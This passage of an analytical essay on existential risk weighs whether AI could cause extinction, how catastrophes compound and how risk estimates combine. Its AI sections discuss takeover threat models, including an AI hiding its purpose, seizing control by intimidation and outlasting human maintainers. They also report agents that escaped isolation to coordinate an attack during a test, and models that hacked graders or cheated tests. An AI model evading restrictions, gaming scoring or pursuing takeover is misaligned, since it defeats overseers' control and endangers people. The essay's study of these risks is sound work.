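- control over the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help and to avoid detection
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it have died

Vermeer says that an AI without all four would fail, and calls extinction by AI very hard but not impossible. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the team ruled out only one of the three cases. Their hypothesis was also easy to defend, because only a conclusive scenario, rather than a merely possible one, could refute it.

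The first requirement is also easier to meet than it seems. The AI in *AI 2027* aims to gather resources and remove threats, and it seeks human extinction only because it decides that people are in the way. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) mainly argues that AI could cause a catastrophe without hostility or any explicit intention to harm, through misalignment, misuse, failing organisations and competition. RAND says that extinction would require an actor to seek it. Both could be right, because Sienicki and Sienicki also count permanent collapse and disempowerment as catastrophes.

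### Why three separate answers are not enough

RAND examined its three cases separately and did not work through a combination. It acknowledged that a capable enemy might realistically use several methods together. For example, a pathogen would not need to be as lethal if nuclear weapons struck the surviving population centres. RAND also warned that a greatly reduced population would be more vulnerable to the next disaster.

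So the study's conclusion about nuclear weapons applies only when they must cause all the deaths. It doesn't show that they would add nothing after a pandemic. The study is therefore not evidence against a triple scenario, a question RAND raised but did not investigate.

A combined attack might still fail. If a disease left 800,000 survivors and a second attack killed 99 per cent of them, about 8,000 people would remain. That is more than the few thousand in Vermeer's example, although they might be too scattered to form a single community. The second attack would probably kill a smaller share, because the survivors would not be a random sample. People on a remote island, for example, could escape both an epidemic and a nuclear war because of their isolation.

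An AI that uses more weapons must also take control of more systems without anyone noticing, and the weapons may damage what it needs. A nuclear war would wreck power grids and data centres. The Sociable reports RAND's judgement that the infrastructure AI now depends on would almost certainly shut down if enough people died. In *AI 2027*, the AI avoids this problem because it has a robot economy before it attacks, and it uses drones to deal with the survivors. The scenario meets all four of RAND's requirements, but only by assuming them.

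### An AI in no hurry

In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on extinction risks, asked why a superhuman AI would limit itself to the three methods RAND's human researchers had thought of. Its main objection was that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of 9 million, surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. An AI might likewise take power by showing its strength, spreading persuasive stories or hiring people. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and over any length of time.

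If this is right, much of the difficulty RAND describes disappears. An AI in control could order people to build the robots that will replace them, so it would not need to survive a sudden collapse. It could also spend decades searching for isolated communities. One comment in the discussion goes further, saying the AI would have billions of years to carry out its plan.

Rotterdam is a poor guide to how long such control would last. The Germans had invaded four days earlier and had already overrun much of the country, so the bombing alone did not cause the surrender. The occupation also ended after five years, because powerful armies elsewhere were still fighting. An AI that controlled only one country would have similar enemies. The claim that it would have unlimited time holds only if it controls the whole world permanently, which is much harder than frightening one government into surrender.

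Another commenter answered that the Observatory had changed the question. RAND had deliberately limited its study to methods that could kill everyone, the commenter argued, and losing control does not make nuclear weapons any more capable of that. The Observatory replied that control does make killing easier, since a ruler can order some people to kill others, as past genocides show.

RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone, while the Observatory asks whether an AI could take control and keep it. Showing that an AI could take over does not show that it would then cause extinction, because it might leave people alive if they were useful or posed no threat.

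However, that last step may not matter for existential risk in the wider sense, because humans who had permanently lost control would already have lost most of their future potential. In that sense, the existential catastrophe in *AI 2027* happens around the end of 2027, and the biological weapons come later. RAND's result is more useful under a definition that, like the U.S. Code's, counts only extinction as existential.

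### What the evidence of 2026 supports

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that current systems cannot cause a loss of control. They would have to become much better at long-term planning, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. But Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted in ways that resemble the rogue systems people fear.

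In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. A week after the attack ended, OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. The agents' main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored. The incident is good evidence that agents can coordinate and get around restrictions for a few days, but it does little to show that they want power.

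| Assumed capability | Evidence by October 2026 | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| Goals that conflict with the developers' | Models have cheated in training and tests to get better scores | Supports the conflict, but not a lasting plan to take over |
| Evading restrictions and coordinating | The Hugging Face attack | Supports it for days, but not for years |
| Winning over a government in secret | No direct test | Untested |
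| Making a biological weapon | Useful answers on a computer, no significant effect for novices in the largest laboratory trial | Untested for an AI that directs the work itself |
| Running robots | Laboratory robots have followed AI-written instructions | Supports narrow tasks only |
| Surviving without human maintainers | None | Untested |
| Molecular manufacturing | Protein design, but no assembler | Needs a new invention |

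When *AI 2027* appeared, evidence was already growing that training can teach AI models things their developers did not intend. *AI 2027* mentions an OpenAI model that hacked its grading system during training and wrote "let's hack" in its reasoning, and an Anthropic model that took biased actions because it expected a reward for them. Nobody has observed such habits growing into a stable goal of removing humans, and this is the most disputed step in all three scenarios.

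Political skill may be a smaller obstacle. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say their scenario would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist. But the AI in their scenario must also hide its purpose from officials and rival companies for years, and a short experiment cannot show whether an AI could do this.

The evidence about robots could change fastest. RAND has warned elsewhere that, if robots become common, millions of them could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. It also thinks that robots will do more good than harm in most settings and that existing security practices could reduce the danger. Another RAND study includes a scenario in which AI controls robots, drones, and water and power supplies. Controlling machines would not by itself make an AI independent of people. To survive alone, it would need robots that can repair power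 stations, replace worn-out chips and make more robots, along with the mines and factories that supply them.

Such an industry would be hard to hide, so governments would have early warning of it. In *AI 2027*, they watch it grow and approve more land for it.

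## Can one catastrophe cause, worsen or prevent another?

One disaster can cause another, prevent a later one, or make it deadlier. The familiar example is an epidemic after a nuclear war. One of the sequences that researchers have worked out most carefully begins with an attempt to stop global warming.

### A collapse that brings back the heat

Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013), in *Double Catastrophe*, imagine that governments cool the planet by injecting reflective particles into the stratosphere. This kind of geoengineering might cost as little as several billion dollars a year. It does not remove greenhouse gases, so in the scenario they keep building up while temperatures stay level.

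The particles that postpone warming fall back to the surface within about five years, so someone has to keep replacing them. Governments would have strong reasons to do so, but a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other disaster could destroy their ability to continue. The postponed warming would then arrive at about 2 degrees per decade, ten times the rate when the paper appeared.

The survivors of the first disaster live mostly in isolated farming regions that are running out of fuel and fertiliser. In a stable climate they could probably manage, as people did for thousands of years before tractors. With rapid warming, the crops that suit a region could change every few years, and the survivors might not know what to plant or have the seeds. Stored food and trade between regions would help them through some bad harvests. Baum and colleagues can't rule out extinction, but they think the survivors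 might adapt and rebuild.

The danger of a sudden halt to solar geoengineering depends heavily on the size of the disaster that causes it. If one country ran the project alone, a local collapse could stop it, but other countries could take over the injections and phase them out slowly. A project run by a broad coalition would be harder to stop, but a disaster that did stop it would leave hardly anyone able to restart it. Sceptics add that this disaster would have to be oddly specific, grounding every suitable aircraft and balloon for months while leaving survivors for the resulting warming to threaten.

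A nuclear war might stop a geoengineering program that cools the planet with particles in the atmosphere, and it would also fill the sky with smoke. Temperatures would drop sharply and then climb fast as the smoke and particles cleared, which might be even harder to survive than the warming alone. Without geoengineering, a nuclear winter during intense global warming could instead bring average temperatures closer to normal. So two disasters together are not always worse than the sum of their separate effects.

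Baum and colleagues used the scenario to derive a rule for deciding whether to start cooling the planet. They count only the permanent loss of advanced civilisation, and they assume that the cooling works well for as long as it lasts. The risk of not cooling the planet is then roughly the probability that climate change alone permanently destroys civilisation. The risk of cooling it is the probability of a collapse that people would otherwise recover from, multiplied by the probability that sudden warming makes that collapse permanent.

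Suppose, for illustration, that climate change alone has a 1 in 1,000 chance of ending civilisation for good, and that a collapse big enough to stop geoengineering injections has a 5 per cent chance. Geoengineering would be the greater danger if the resulting sudden warming made more than 1 in 50 of those collapses permanent. Nobody knows whether the real share is above or below that.

The rule also assumes that cooling doesn't change the chance of a collapse, though the paper notes that this may be wrong. A dispute over who sets the world's temperature could start a war, but a cooler world might be better able to withstand one.

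*Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* confirms that researchers still debate how serious and how manageable a sudden stop to SRM would be. They also disagree about what to do in the meantime. In *A Fate Worse Than Warming*, Tang and Kemp (2024) want rigorous analysis because intervening could have dramatic unforeseen consequences. Baum and colleagues see a possible case for not developing the technology, since future leaders in a hotter world might be unable to resist using it. Scientists could address both concerns by modelling the harms without building the equipment.

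### Why a society can fall further than it was pushed

The double catastrophe scenario assumes an initial collapse. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction* (2007), the economist Robin Hanson explains why a society might lose far more than the original disaster destroyed. Modern production needs electricity, water, transport, medicine and many other specialised systems, and a long failure of one can make the others fail.

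A catastrophe can also make cooperation fail. People behave well partly because they expect to need one another later. A judge who would normally refuse a bribe may accept one if his life depends on it. Once people expect judges to take bribes, they stop investing in anything a thief could take.

Hanson then looks at how often disasters of different sizes occur. For many kinds of disaster, the chance that an event's severity exceeds *s* is proportional to *s* raised to the power −α. A low α means that very large events are fairly common compared with small ones.

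| Disaster, measured by deaths | α | Of 100 events above a given size, how many are at least ten times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorist attacks | 1.4 | 4 |
| Hurricanes | 0.58 | 26 |
| Wars | 0.41 | 39 |
| Measles and whooping cough | 0.26 | 55 |

When α is below 1, the largest events account for most of the expected deaths, because size grows faster than frequency falls. Hanson concludes that anyone willing to spend money to prevent small wars should spend far more to prevent enormous ones.

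But this pattern comes from events that most of humanity survived, and it may not hold for larger ones. Measles and whooping cough are a particularly poor guide to a plague that kills billions. Hanson acknowledges that researchers dispute how widely such patterns apply and uses them only as a reference case.

Even if the pattern holds, the chance of extinction depends on how much people differ in their ability to survive. If everyone is about equally vulnerable, Hanson's figures for war imply roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an event that kills everyone. If distance, health and stored wealth greatly affect who survives, the chance falls below 1 in 3 million.

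He assumes that the species would need at least 100 survivors living near one another, since groups of about 70 seem to have colonised Polynesia and the Americas. Under the more hopeful assumption, the yearly chance of falling below that number is about 1 in 500,000. The two assumptions give extinction risks that differ by a factor of 500, and we can't tell from past wars which is right.

His figures for the collapse are even less certain. In his example, only one in fifty survivors of the initial disaster also survives the collapse. He calls the underlying estimate of direct deaths speculative. If that estimate is far too pessimistic, so is the idea that the collapse causes most of the deaths.

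### Three layers of defence

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides humanity's protection into prevention, response and resilience. This division helps identify which defences a first disaster has damaged.

| Layer | Purpose | How a first disaster could weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention | Keeps a catastrophe from starting | A war ends arms inspections, or laboratories neglect safety |
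| Response | Keeps a catastrophe from becoming global | An epidemic exhausts medical staff, or a power cut locks emergency plans inside computers |
| Resilience | Keeps a global catastrophe from causing extinction | A famine uses up the food that isolated communities would need |

A danger has to get through every layer to cause extinction. The probability that it does is *p* = *c* × *g* × *e*, where *c* is the chance that a catastrophe occurs, *g* is the chance that it then becomes global, and *e* is the chance that a global catastrophe leads to extinction. Halving any one of the three halves the probability of extinction.

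One disaster can make a later danger more likely to cause extinction by weakening several defences at once. Suppose a danger has a 10 per cent chance of getting through prevention, 10 per cent of getting through response and 1 per cent of getting through resilience. It then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing extinction. If an earlier disaster doubles all three chances, the risk of extinction rises to 8 in 10,000.

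How much this matters depends on how long the weakness lasts. If the danger is otherwise spread evenly over a century, the eightfold increase raises the century's risk by about a third if it lasts five years, and makes it four and a half times as high if it lasts fifty. These figures are invented. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say that they did not model interactions between risks, but that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction when neither would have done so alone.

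A much smaller disaster in 1977 shows how one event can indirectly cause another by disabling an ordinary safety measure. A terrorist bomb closed an airport in the Canary Islands, and air traffic controllers diverted its flights to Tenerife. So many aircraft crowded the airfield there that pilots had to taxi along the runway, which they would normally have kept clear for take-off. Two of the planes collided in what is still the deadliest accident in aviation history. The people who planned the bombing could not have foreseen the crash.

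A first disaster can also strengthen a layer of defence against another. Travel restrictions during a pandemic could delay research into a treatment, but they might also hinder terrorists.

### War between great powers

A war between great powers could damage all three layers at once and add new dangers. In *Modelling Great Power conflict as an existential risk factor* (2022), Stephen Clare put the chance of a serious direct conflict between great powers before 2100 at about 35 per cent, and the chance of a war deadlier than the Second World War at about 10 per cent. He estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe from such a war at 1 to 2 per cent.

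More than 99 per cent of that risk comes from future weapons. War increases it by making governments more willing to use them. Clare put the chance that militaries would deploy powerful new weapons at 5 to 30 per cent if the great powers stayed at peace and 30 to 70 per cent if they fought. He describes these numbers as intuitions, and several of the academics he consulted disliked the model because it left out so many feedback effects.

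He was much less worried about a second disaster striking a world weakened by war. Even if a great-power war occurred, he put the risk from that sequence at about 1 in 10,000. One reason was that the war would have to leave humanity extremely vulnerable without killing everyone. He also relied on calculations by the researcher Luisa Rodriguez. If 800,000 people survived in 80 separate groups, each with a 90 per cent chance of dying out, the chance that all 80 would die out is about 1 in 4,600.

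That figure is correct only if each group's survival is independent of the others'. A local drought or a feud might kill one group and spare the next, but the rapid warming in the double catastrophe would reach all of them. If a single cause either killed every group or spared them all, the chance of extinction would be close to 90 per cent instead of a fraction of 1 per cent. So a second disaster is far more dangerous if it is global, and Clare's reassurance applies best to local disasters.

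Tension between great powers can do harm even without a war. Governments that expect a war find it harder to agree on controls, and they take bigger risks with new weapons. But rivalry may also help, because countries with different policies are less likely to make the same mistake, and defences built against an enemy could also protect against accidents.

Clare left tension out of his model because he was so unsure of its net effect. His figure of 1 to 2 per cent therefore omits the most obvious common cause and covers only what might follow from an actual war or from the use of new weapons.

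### Damage that builds up slowly

A society can also lose its defences without a great disaster. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses. In the decisive hypothesis, one abrupt event, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system, destroys humanity or its future. In the accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions caused by AI weaken society until a further shock, possibly one that a healthier society would easily have survived, causes an irrecoverable collapse.

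Kasirzadeh draws on systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another. A disturbance starts in one place, spreads through connected systems, and grows as other failures add to it. At some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. For example, a government might respond to unrest with AI surveillance, citizens might resist, and the government might respond with more surveillance until few people trust the government.

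Her main example is set in 2040. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made public debate nearly impossible. Criminals break into household devices and use them to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Small laboratories with little expertise use AI to make deadlier pathogens. This last development goes well beyond the evidence from the laboratory trial with novices, but the scenario would still work without it.

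The accumulative hypothesis is useful because it connects everyday harms, such as surveillance and unemployment, with extreme ones, such as extinction. People who worry about one kind of harm often dismiss the other as minor or a distraction. If Kasirzadeh is right, some policies would help with both.

But damage accumulates only if it arrives faster than people repair it. A country that recovers fully from each cyberattack before the next one is no closer to collapse after twenty attacks. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but assumes that the overall trend is still downwards. She leaves other researchers to work out where the critical thresholds lie. Without known thresholds, it is hard to distinguish a society near collapse from one that has many problems.

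Researchers could check whether recovery takes longer after each shock. Ecologists use this slowing as a warning that a lake or forest may be about to change abruptly. Slower recovery would not show that a collapse would be permanent, which is a much stronger claim.

### The First World War and the influenza of 1918

The influenza pandemic of 1918 overlapped with the First World War, and historians broadly agree that the war helped it spread. Armies packed men into camps, trains and troopships, and took many doctors and nurses away from civilian hospitals. Governments censored alarming news. In September 1918, about 200,000 people attended a parade in Philadelphia to promote war bonds, although influenza had already reached the city. The city's hospitals were overflowing within days.

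Researchers still dispute where the 1918 influenza pandemic began. The historian John Barry has argued for rural Kansas, the virologist John Oxford for a British army camp at Étaples in France, and the historian Mark Humphries for northern China, from which labourers travelled to the Western Front. The First World War may have caused the pandemic if the virus emerged at Étaples, but it probably only spread an existing infection if the virus came from Kansas or China.

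The biologist Paul Ewald suggested that the war made the virus deadlier. Severe illness usually keeps people at home, where they infect few others, but armies moved their sickest soldiers through crowded trains and hospitals, which could have favoured the most harmful strains. Too few samples survive from before and during the pandemic to test the idea properly.

The 1918 influenza pandemic killed many people far from the trenches of the First World War. India lost perhaps 12 to 20 million people, more than any other country, and the failure of the monsoon had left many people there hungry. Comparing the pandemic with later ones doesn't settle how much the war contributed. The influenza pandemics of 1957 and 1968 killed a much smaller share of the world's population in peacetime, but they involved different viruses, and doctors by then had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often followed.

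The two Samoan territories are a better comparison because both belonged to countries at war. New Zealand had seized the western islands from Germany in 1914, and in November 1918 its officials let passengers land from a ship with influenza on board. About a fifth of the islands' population died. The governor of nearby American Samoa imposed a strict quarantine, and nobody there died of the disease. The response therefore made a large difference, even though the war had made the danger worse.

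The case is strong evidence that war can amplify a pandemic, and much weaker evidence that war can start one. It does not support the idea that such a combination leads to global collapse. Baum and colleagues point out that the war and the influenza together left industry intact in the United States and other major countries, so even a disaster on that scale would not have stopped a broad geoengineering coalition. Clare adds that the world wars are not noticeable on a graph of world population. A nuclear war could be very different because it could destroy industry as well as lives.

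### When a smaller catastrophe prevents a larger one

A catastrophe can also prevent a worse one. Shovelain and Turchin, whose model assumes exponential technological growth, suggest that smaller catastrophes may become possible before larger ones. If a smaller catastrophe halted that growth, the larger ones might never become possible.

By one estimate, smaller catastrophes are two or three times as likely as larger ones. At those odds, even if a smaller catastrophe always prevented anything worse, a larger one would come first in a quarter to a third of cases.

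In this argument, a "smaller" catastrophe is one that stops technological progress for a considerable time without killing everyone, whether or not civilisation ever rebuilds. But a collapse without recovery would itself be an existential catastrophe in the wider sense of the term, so humanity would not have avoided one.

The disaster would therefore have to be severe enough to stop dangerous research around the world and mild enough for people to recover. That range may be narrow. The Second World War killed about 3 per cent of humanity and produced nuclear weapons. COVID-19 closed many laboratories in 2020, but OpenAI released GPT-3 that year, and the pandemic sped up work on mRNA vaccines.

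A disaster might instead frighten governments into better controls. Shovelain and Turchin want a global system that would license a limited number of people and organisations to use dangerous technologies, and would check that they follow safety rules. They propose this separately and don't predict that a catastrophe would bring it about.

Less severe events have prompted preventive measures before. Within a year of the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had set up a direct communications link and signed a partial ban on nuclear tests. The crisis was only a near miss, which suggests that a scare can be enough to make governments act. The response to COVID-19 was much slower. Members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, more than five years after the outbreak began.

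A first disaster can make a second one more or less likely, depending partly on what the second one requires. A societal collapse would set back advanced AI and molecular manufacturing because both depend on industry and research. Nuclear warheads already exist and natural pathogens need no industry, so a collapse would mainly remove protection against them.

The effect of the first disaster also depends on how it starts. An accident that frightens every government gives rivals a shared reason to accept limits. A war that killed as many people would give them reasons to hide their research and speed it up, and the winner might see no need to limit itself.

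Shovelain and Turchin warn that if the number of people with access to dangerous technology grows very quickly, many smaller catastrophes could happen at once, before anyone has time to learn from the first, and together amount to a global one.

Finally, a halt to dangerous research is useful only if it lasts longer than the weakness that comes with it, or if people use it well. Survivors who still had libraries and working factories might resume the research within a decade, possibly before they had rebuilt hospitals or treaties. If only a hundred people were left, Hanson estimates that humanity could take up to 20,000 years to regain today's population and productivity. The halt would then be long, but humanity would be unable to make vaccines for most of it.

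## How should the probabilities of several causes be combined?

When one disaster makes another more likely, the link between them can lower the total risk to humanity as well as raise it. It can lower the total if either disaster alone would kill everyone. If the disasters are deadly mainly in combination, it raises the total, sometimes several times over. Adding up the separate risks gives a nearly correct total in the first case but a badly wrong one in the second.

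### When one cause is enough

Suppose that, over the coming century, a runaway AI has a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, an engineered pathogen 5 per cent and a nuclear war 1 per cent. (These figures are invented.) Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, the AI would kill everyone in 100, the pathogen in 50 and the war in 10.

If no future contains more than one of these disasters, 160 futures end in extinction and the total is 16 per cent, which is the sum of the three risks and the maximum possible. The total is at least 10 per cent because the AI is fatal in 100 futures, and it would be exactly 10 per cent if the pathogen and the war were fatal only in futures where the AI was fatal too.

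Most calculations assume that the risks are independent, meaning that one disaster makes the others neither more nor less likely. The planner then multiplies the chances of escaping each disaster and subtracts the result from 1:

1 − (0.90 × 0.95 × 0.99) = 0.154

If the risks are independent, the total is therefore 15.4 per cent. This is close to the sum because two rare disasters are unlikely to both happen. Adding becomes less accurate as the risks grow larger or more numerous. Ten independent risks of 10 per cent each add up to 100 per cent, but the chance that at least one of them is fatal is only 65 per cent.

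Risks are positively correlated if a future with one disaster is more likely than average to contain another. If AI is fatal to humanity in 100 possible futures and a pathogen in 50, greater overlap between the two groups reduces the number of futures that end in extinction, provided the 100 and the 50 stay fixed. This is because a future in which both disasters would be fatal counts as only one extinction.

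Suppose a war between great powers, the common cause discussed earlier, has a 20 per cent chance of happening and raises all three risks.

| Fatal disaster | If there is a war | If there is no war | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway AI | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Engineered pathogen | 17% | 2% | 5% |
| Nuclear exchange | 3% | 0.5% | 1% |
| At least one of them | 43.6% | 7.4% | 14.6% |

The overall risks of 10, 5 and 1 per cent are the same as before, but the total has fallen from 15.4 to 14.6 per cent. Those risks already include the extra danger from war, which is concentrated in a fifth of the futures. The total is lower because of that concentration, not because the war makes anyone safer. Preventing the war would halve the total, to 7.4 per cent.

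A planner who estimated each risk for a peaceful century, without considering war, would also arrive at 7.4 per cent. After learning about the war, this planner should raise all three figures, which would double the total. So correlation lowers the total only if the individual figures stay fixed, and a newly discovered link is often a reason to change them.

The individual figures can also be ambiguous. "A 5 per cent risk from pathogens" might mean a 5 per cent chance that a pathogen kills everyone, or that one would do so if nothing else did first. Adding the risks gives the exact total under the first meaning, because only one cause can kill everyone, but a slightly high total under the second, because the causes can overlap. Surveys seldom include a definition, but for risks of this size the choice changes the total by less than a percentage point.

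### When it takes two

Now suppose two events that are survivable on their own, such as a nuclear war and a severe pandemic, each have a 20 per cent chance of happening this century. The chance of extinction is 0.1 per cent if only one happens and 5 per cent if both do. These numbers are also invented. The total probability of extinction depends heavily on how often the events coincide.

| How often both happen | How often only one happens | Risk from one alone | Risk from both together | Total risk of extinction |
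|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 40% | 0.04% | 0% | 0.04% |
| 4% (independent) | 32% | 0.032% | 0.2% | 0.232% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.02% | 0.5% | 0.52% |
| 20% (always together) | 0% | 0% | 1% | 1% |

Here correlation raises the total. If both events happen in 10 per cent of cases instead of 4, the risk more than doubles, although neither event is more likely. The risk rises 25-fold between the top and bottom rows. When any one cause was enough, it ranged only from 10 to 16 per cent.

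A planner who studied each event alone and added the results would get 0.04 per cent. That is about a sixth of the true total if the events are independent, and a thirteenth of it if both happen in 10 per cent of cases. Most of the risk would be missing from every single-cause study. (Which of the two events deserves the blame for it is a separate problem.)

Both situations follow the same formula. Write P(A) and P(B) for the chances of the two events. Let *a* be the chance of extinction if only A happens, *b* the chance if only B happens, and *c* the chance if both do:

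total = *a* × P(A) + *b* × P(B) + (*c* − *a* − *b*) × P(both)

More overlap raises the total if *c* is greater than *a* plus *b*, as in the example, where *c* is 5 per cent and *a* and *b* are each 0.1 per cent. If each event is certain to be fatal, then *a*, *b* and *c* all equal 1, the bracket equals −1, and more overlap lowers the total.

The bracket is the interaction effect that Undheim and Ahmad built into their Stanford scenarios, measured in extinction risk instead of economic output. Nobody has measured it for any pair of global catastrophes, so a planner who claims that a combination is especially dangerous is making a claim about *c* without data. The 1918 influenza suggests that war can make a pandemic worse, but it doesn't show by how much.

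When one event can trigger another, the danger increases mainly because P(both) rises. Suppose the war raises the chance of the pandemic from 20 to 50 per cent. Both then happen in 10 per cent of cases, as in the third row, and the pandemic's overall chance rises to 26 per cent. The total is 0.526 per cent, almost the same as the 0.52 in the table, so the additional pandemics add very little. If the first event instead makes the second impossible, as when a collapse ends work on advanced AI, the top row applies.

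The number of estimates needed quickly becomes unmanageable as more events are considered. Four events can occur in 15 different combinations, counting each event alone. For each combination, a planner needs the probability that exactly those events happen and the probability of extinction if they do, which makes 30 numbers. Knowing how strongly each pair of events is correlated is not enough to determine them all. It is difficult to get even one conditional probability of extinction from experts.

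### Totals that don't match their parts

The limits for sufficient causes provide a check on published estimates. If the list of causes is complete and the estimates are consistent, the total probability must be at least the largest probability given for any single cause and at most the sum of the probabilities for all the causes.

*Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) collected the guesses of people at an Oxford conference on such risks. Their overall estimate of the chance of extinction before 2100 was 19 per cent. The median respondent gave 5 per cent to weapons made with molecular nanotechnology, 5 to superintelligent AI, 4 to all wars, 2 to an engineered pandemic and 1 to nuclear war. The medians for a nanotechnology accident, a natural pandemic and nuclear terrorism add up to 0.58 per cent. Together, all these medians come to 17.58 per cent, but the figure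 for all wars already includes nuclear war, so the correct sum is 16.58 per cent, which is too low to account for the published total of 19.

The respondents also estimated how likely each danger was to kill at least a million people. The eight median estimates add up to 273 per cent, which is possible because one century can contain several wars and pandemics on that scale. Adding is therefore the wrong way to combine the chances of disasters that can happen more than once.

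Nanotechnology accounts for a third of the survey's 16.58% total. ÓhÉigeartaigh observes that this total is similar to Ord's one in six, but their components differ. The 2008 respondents gave AI half the probability that Ord later did, and they considered nanotechnology slightly more dangerous than AI. The agreement between the totals therefore supports either figure less than it seems to.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the risk at 1 in 10 for AI that does not share human goals, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics, 1 in 30 for unforeseen human-made dangers and 1 in 50 for other human-made dangers. He gave nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage 1 in 1,000 each, and natural pandemics and other natural disasters 1 in 10,000 each. These estimates sum to 19 per cent. If the risks were independent, the total would be 17.8 per cent, which is consistent with his rounded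 total of one in six. He meant each estimate to show only the right order of magnitude, so we cannot infer from them whether he thought the risks were correlated.

Ord's total would not change much even if critics are right that his figures for pandemics and climate change are too high. Removing engineered pandemics entirely would leave it at about 15 per cent, because AI and unforeseen dangers contribute so much of it.

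The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected estimates for individual causes and for totals more carefully. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, had 169 people forecast long-term dangers, argue in teams and revise their answers. Some were experts, and others were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the results on AI with the institute, the organisers asked for the totals separately rather than calculating them from the estimates for each cause.

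| Estimate | What counts | Largest part | Sum of parts | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom's survey | Extinction by 2100 | 5% (AI, and nanotechnology weapons) | 16.6% | 19% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe by 2120 | 10% (AI) | 19.0% | 16.7% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 4% (nuclear weapons) | 8.0% | 9.05% |
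| Superforecasters in the tournament | Fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% (AI) | 0.47% | 1% |

Only Ord's total lies within the limits. The superforecasters' total for extinction is more than twice the sum of their estimates for the individual causes, which are 0.38 per cent for AI, 0.074 per cent for nuclear weapons, 0.012 per cent for pathogens and 0.004 per cent for natural disasters other than disease.

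The missing half a percentage point may partly reflect the superforecasters' estimate of combined scenarios. A forecaster who thought a nuclear war followed by a pandemic could wipe out humanity, but that neither could do it alone, might include this risk in the total and in none of the parts. But the lists were also incomplete. Respondents to the Oxford survey suggested other dangers, such as a totalitarian world government, climate disasters, physics experiments and threats nobody can yet specify. The tournament's organisers left pathogens out of the main questions because their funders worried about spreading dangerous ideas, and asked about them in a separate survey afterwards. The 1 per cent may also be a convenient round number. Even with a complete list and no combined scenarios, the parts might not add up to the total, because they are medians.

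### Why medians need not add up

Imagine three forecasters who consider the same three dangers, each enough for extinction.

| | AI | Pathogens | Nuclear war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 1% | 1% | 12% |
| Forecaster 2 | 1% | 10% | 1% | 12% |
| Forecaster 3 | 1% | 1% | 10% | 12% |
| Median | 1% | 1% | 1% | 12% |

Each forecaster's estimates are consistent, and none of the forecasters believes in combined scenarios. Yet the median risks for individual causes add up to 3 per cent, while the median total risk is 12 per cent. This is because a median doesn't depend on how high the highest estimate is. Each forecaster's high estimate for their main worry therefore doesn't raise the median for that cause, but it still counts towards that forecaster's total.

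The error can also go the other way. If each forecaster gave nothing to a different danger and 5 per cent to the other two, the medians would add up to 15 per cent, although everyone's total was 10. Averages don't have this problem. The average risks in the table are 4 per cent each and add up to 12. But a few extreme answers can change an average a lot, so researchers usually prefer medians.

The medians come closer to adding up when the same people worry most about every cause. If forecasters ranked in the same order on every question, the same person would be in the middle each time, and the medians would be that person's estimates. The tournament's forecasts partly fit this pattern. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that predictions were highly correlated across topics, so people who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher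 ones for biology and nuclear weapons. The medians were therefore probably less misleading than in the example, but no one can work out the size of the effect from the medians alone.

This correlation is between people's opinions, so it is not evidence that the disasters themselves are linked. A pessimist may give high probabilities for both AI catastrophe and nuclear war without believing that either would lead to the other.

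The experts' figures are even harder to add up, because the published ones come from different panels. AI specialists put the chance of AI causing extinction at 3 per cent, and a commenter on the announcement notes that nuclear specialists gave nuclear weapons 0.55 per cent. The experts' median for extinction from any cause was 6 per cent. Subtracting the AI and nuclear figures from that total would mix estimates from people who had answered different questions about their own fields.

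### Newer estimates

The tournament's forecasters made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The revised version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives a more recent figure, an average probability of 5 per cent for extinction or near-extinction by 2100 among users of the forecasting website Metaculus in March 2026. AI accounts for about 3 of the 5 percentage points. Because these figures are averages, subtracting one from the other is at least legitimate.

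The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) describes a survey from May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. When told to assume that by 2030 AI could match or surpass the best people at both mental and physical tasks, the median expert gave a 15 per cent chance of such a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and a 10 per cent chance of one related to AI. When told to assume that AI remained only a capable assistant, the median expert gave a 2 per cent chance of an AI-related catastrophe.

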